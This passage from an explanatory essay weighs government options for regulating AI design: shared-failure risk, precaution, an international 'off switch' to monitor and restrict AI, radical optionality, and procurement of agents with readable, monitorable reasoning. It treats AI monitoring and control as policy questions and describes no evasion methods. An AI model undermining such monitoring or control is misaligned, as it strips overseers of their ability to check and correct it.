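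Developers know the most about what a design costs, but their financial interests may lead them to exaggerate the cost of giving up their own designs, or the safety of designs their rivals can't afford. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, and that established companies can afford licensing more easily than start-ups. Lyons doesn't doubt that the executive was sincere. A regulator can trust a company more when it admits something that hurts its business.

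### Shared failures and companies that leave

Requiring one design could also make every company's systems fail together. Suppose five companies use unrelated designs, each with a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw. The chance that all five have one is 1 in 100,000. If they all had to use a single design with the same 10% chance, that chance would rise to 1 in 10. In credit scoring, for example, using different designs could let lenders with sound systems carry on while others fixed theirs.

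But variety increases the risk if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. There would be a 41% chance that at least one of the five unrelated designs has a flaw, compared with 10% for the shared design. The regulator therefore needs to know whether a catastrophe would take one failure or many.

A rule might also push developers abroad. If that reduced *B* from 100 to 70, the threshold would rise from 0.43 to 0.55, and the regulator with a *p* of 0.5 should no longer adopt the rule. How quickly this would happen is uncertain. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If that is right, a country could keep a costly restriction for some months, but not indefinitely, without losing its lead.

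### Precaution, markets and radical optionality

Supporters of precaution think that governments should act before they have proof of harm. In the strictest version, a company may not build a system until it has shown that the system is safe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a less immediate option, in which countries would together build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI. This could eventually lead to a halt in frontier development.

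The case for precaution is strong if *B* is far larger than everything else. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, object that precaution may risk just as much, because advanced AI could prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. If *B* and *H* are both 1,000, the threshold rises back to 0.51. A supporter of precaution can reply that a delayed benefit can still be gained later, whereas extinction is permanent.

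Lyons, of the American Enterprise Institute, would leave the design of AI to markets and courts. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so trials can measure its risks, but a language model can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs. He doubts that a government can certify a model as safe if developers can't predict or eliminate their own models' false statements. Under his approach, companies would test their own products, and lawsuits would gradually reveal which design choices injure people. He cites Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public after its own tests showed that it could find and exploit security flaws. Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to improve their defences.

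This works best for harms that are frequent and small enough to compensate, because courts can learn from many cases. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because the company might be unable to pay and there might be no second case to learn from. Lyons's doubts about government tests also apply to the companies' own tests, and one company's restraint doesn't bind its competitors.

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality," in which governments would avoid strict rules for now but quickly build their ability to understand AI and act on what they learn. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows what form it will take, and that governments will eventually have to oversee it. They also assume that building the necessary institutions takes years, so a government that waits for a clear danger will start too late.

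They would begin with confidential reports to government, whistleblower protections, outside audits and better pay for technical staff. They think these measures would barely slow companies down. They estimate that one abandoned US rule would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. In the example above, if better information raised the test's accuracy from 80% to 90%, the value of waiting would rise from 26 to 33.

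Events in 2026 support the worry that governments are unprepared. According to Lawfare, the White House set up a voluntary process in early June for developers to share models before release. Less than two weeks later, it banned access to Mythos worldwide and blocked the release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

Critics of radical optionality fear that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept that this could happen. They left broader emergency powers out of their plan partly because the US government appeared to be using such powers to punish Anthropic in a contract dispute. A reader of a shorter version of the argument (Bullock 2026) doubted that expert agencies could develop at all after a Supreme Court ruling in June ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence.

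In his newsletter, Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark endorsed all the recommendations. This suggests that companies find them acceptable, though under the plan they also avoid stricter rules for now.

Deciding when to stop preparing and act is harder. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which take effect when a stated condition occurs, but somebody has to choose the condition. The regulator also needs legal authority to respond. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, notes that an option has value only if its holder has a credible right to use it. An agency that detects a dangerous design but needs a new law from Congress may not be able to act before lock-in.

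### Measures short of a permanent design rule

Governments can improve their position without permanently requiring a design. Four measures affect different parts of the calculation:

| Measure | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Improves the evidence for *p* and may lower *C* | Results may come after lock-in |
| Public purchasing | Keeps a possibly safer design in use, which makes lock-in less likely | Affects only companies that want government business |
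| Disclosure | Shows which designs companies use and how well they can monitor them | Depends on honest and comparable reports |
| A design rule that expires unless renewed | Lowers *H*, because a mistaken rule ends by default | May also lower *B* if companies wait for it to end |

Research funding is the easiest to abandon, as ARIA showed when it redirected its grant. It also suits designs with few measurements, such as Scientist AI. Private companies may have little reason to pay for that research if their rivals would benefit equally.

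A government can buy a design for its own use before requiring it of everyone. The US Department of Defense already makes certain cybersecurity standards a condition of its contracts, and Winter and Bullock propose using grants and contracts in the same way to improve security at AI companies. A government could also decide that its own offices will buy only AI agents with readable reasoning. It would learn what they cost and how often monitors caught mistakes, while other customers could still buy other designs. This would work less well for frontier models if government orders were too small to influence how companies train them.

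Disclosure, such as Redwood Research's proposed reports on architecture, costs little and can help every other measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also supports it as a source of evidence for researchers. But disclosure doesn't stop a company from adopting a design that its own reports show is harder to monitor.

An expiring rule is the only one of the four that directly restrains such a company. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends treating all AI policies as provisional and planning from the start how to revise or withdraw them. The benefit of an expiry date can disappear if companies wait for the rule to lapse. Suppose the expiry date lowers *H* from 40 to 10, but *B* also falls from 100 to 60 because companies prepare to bring back the forbidden design. The threshold is then 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43, the same as for the permanent rule.

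How easily a government can correct a rule also depends on who can change it. California's SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Updating the $100 million threshold would have taken a new law, whereas an agency could have changed a threshold in its own regulations much faster. Giving an agency that power makes mistakes easier to correct but leaves important decisions to unelected officials.

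An expiry date is most useful if the regulator will know more by then. A two-year limit on latent reasoning could require companies to fund independent comparisons of small readable and unreadable models, and exempt that research from the limit. Without such comparisons, the legislature might have to vote on renewal with little more evidence than it had at the start.
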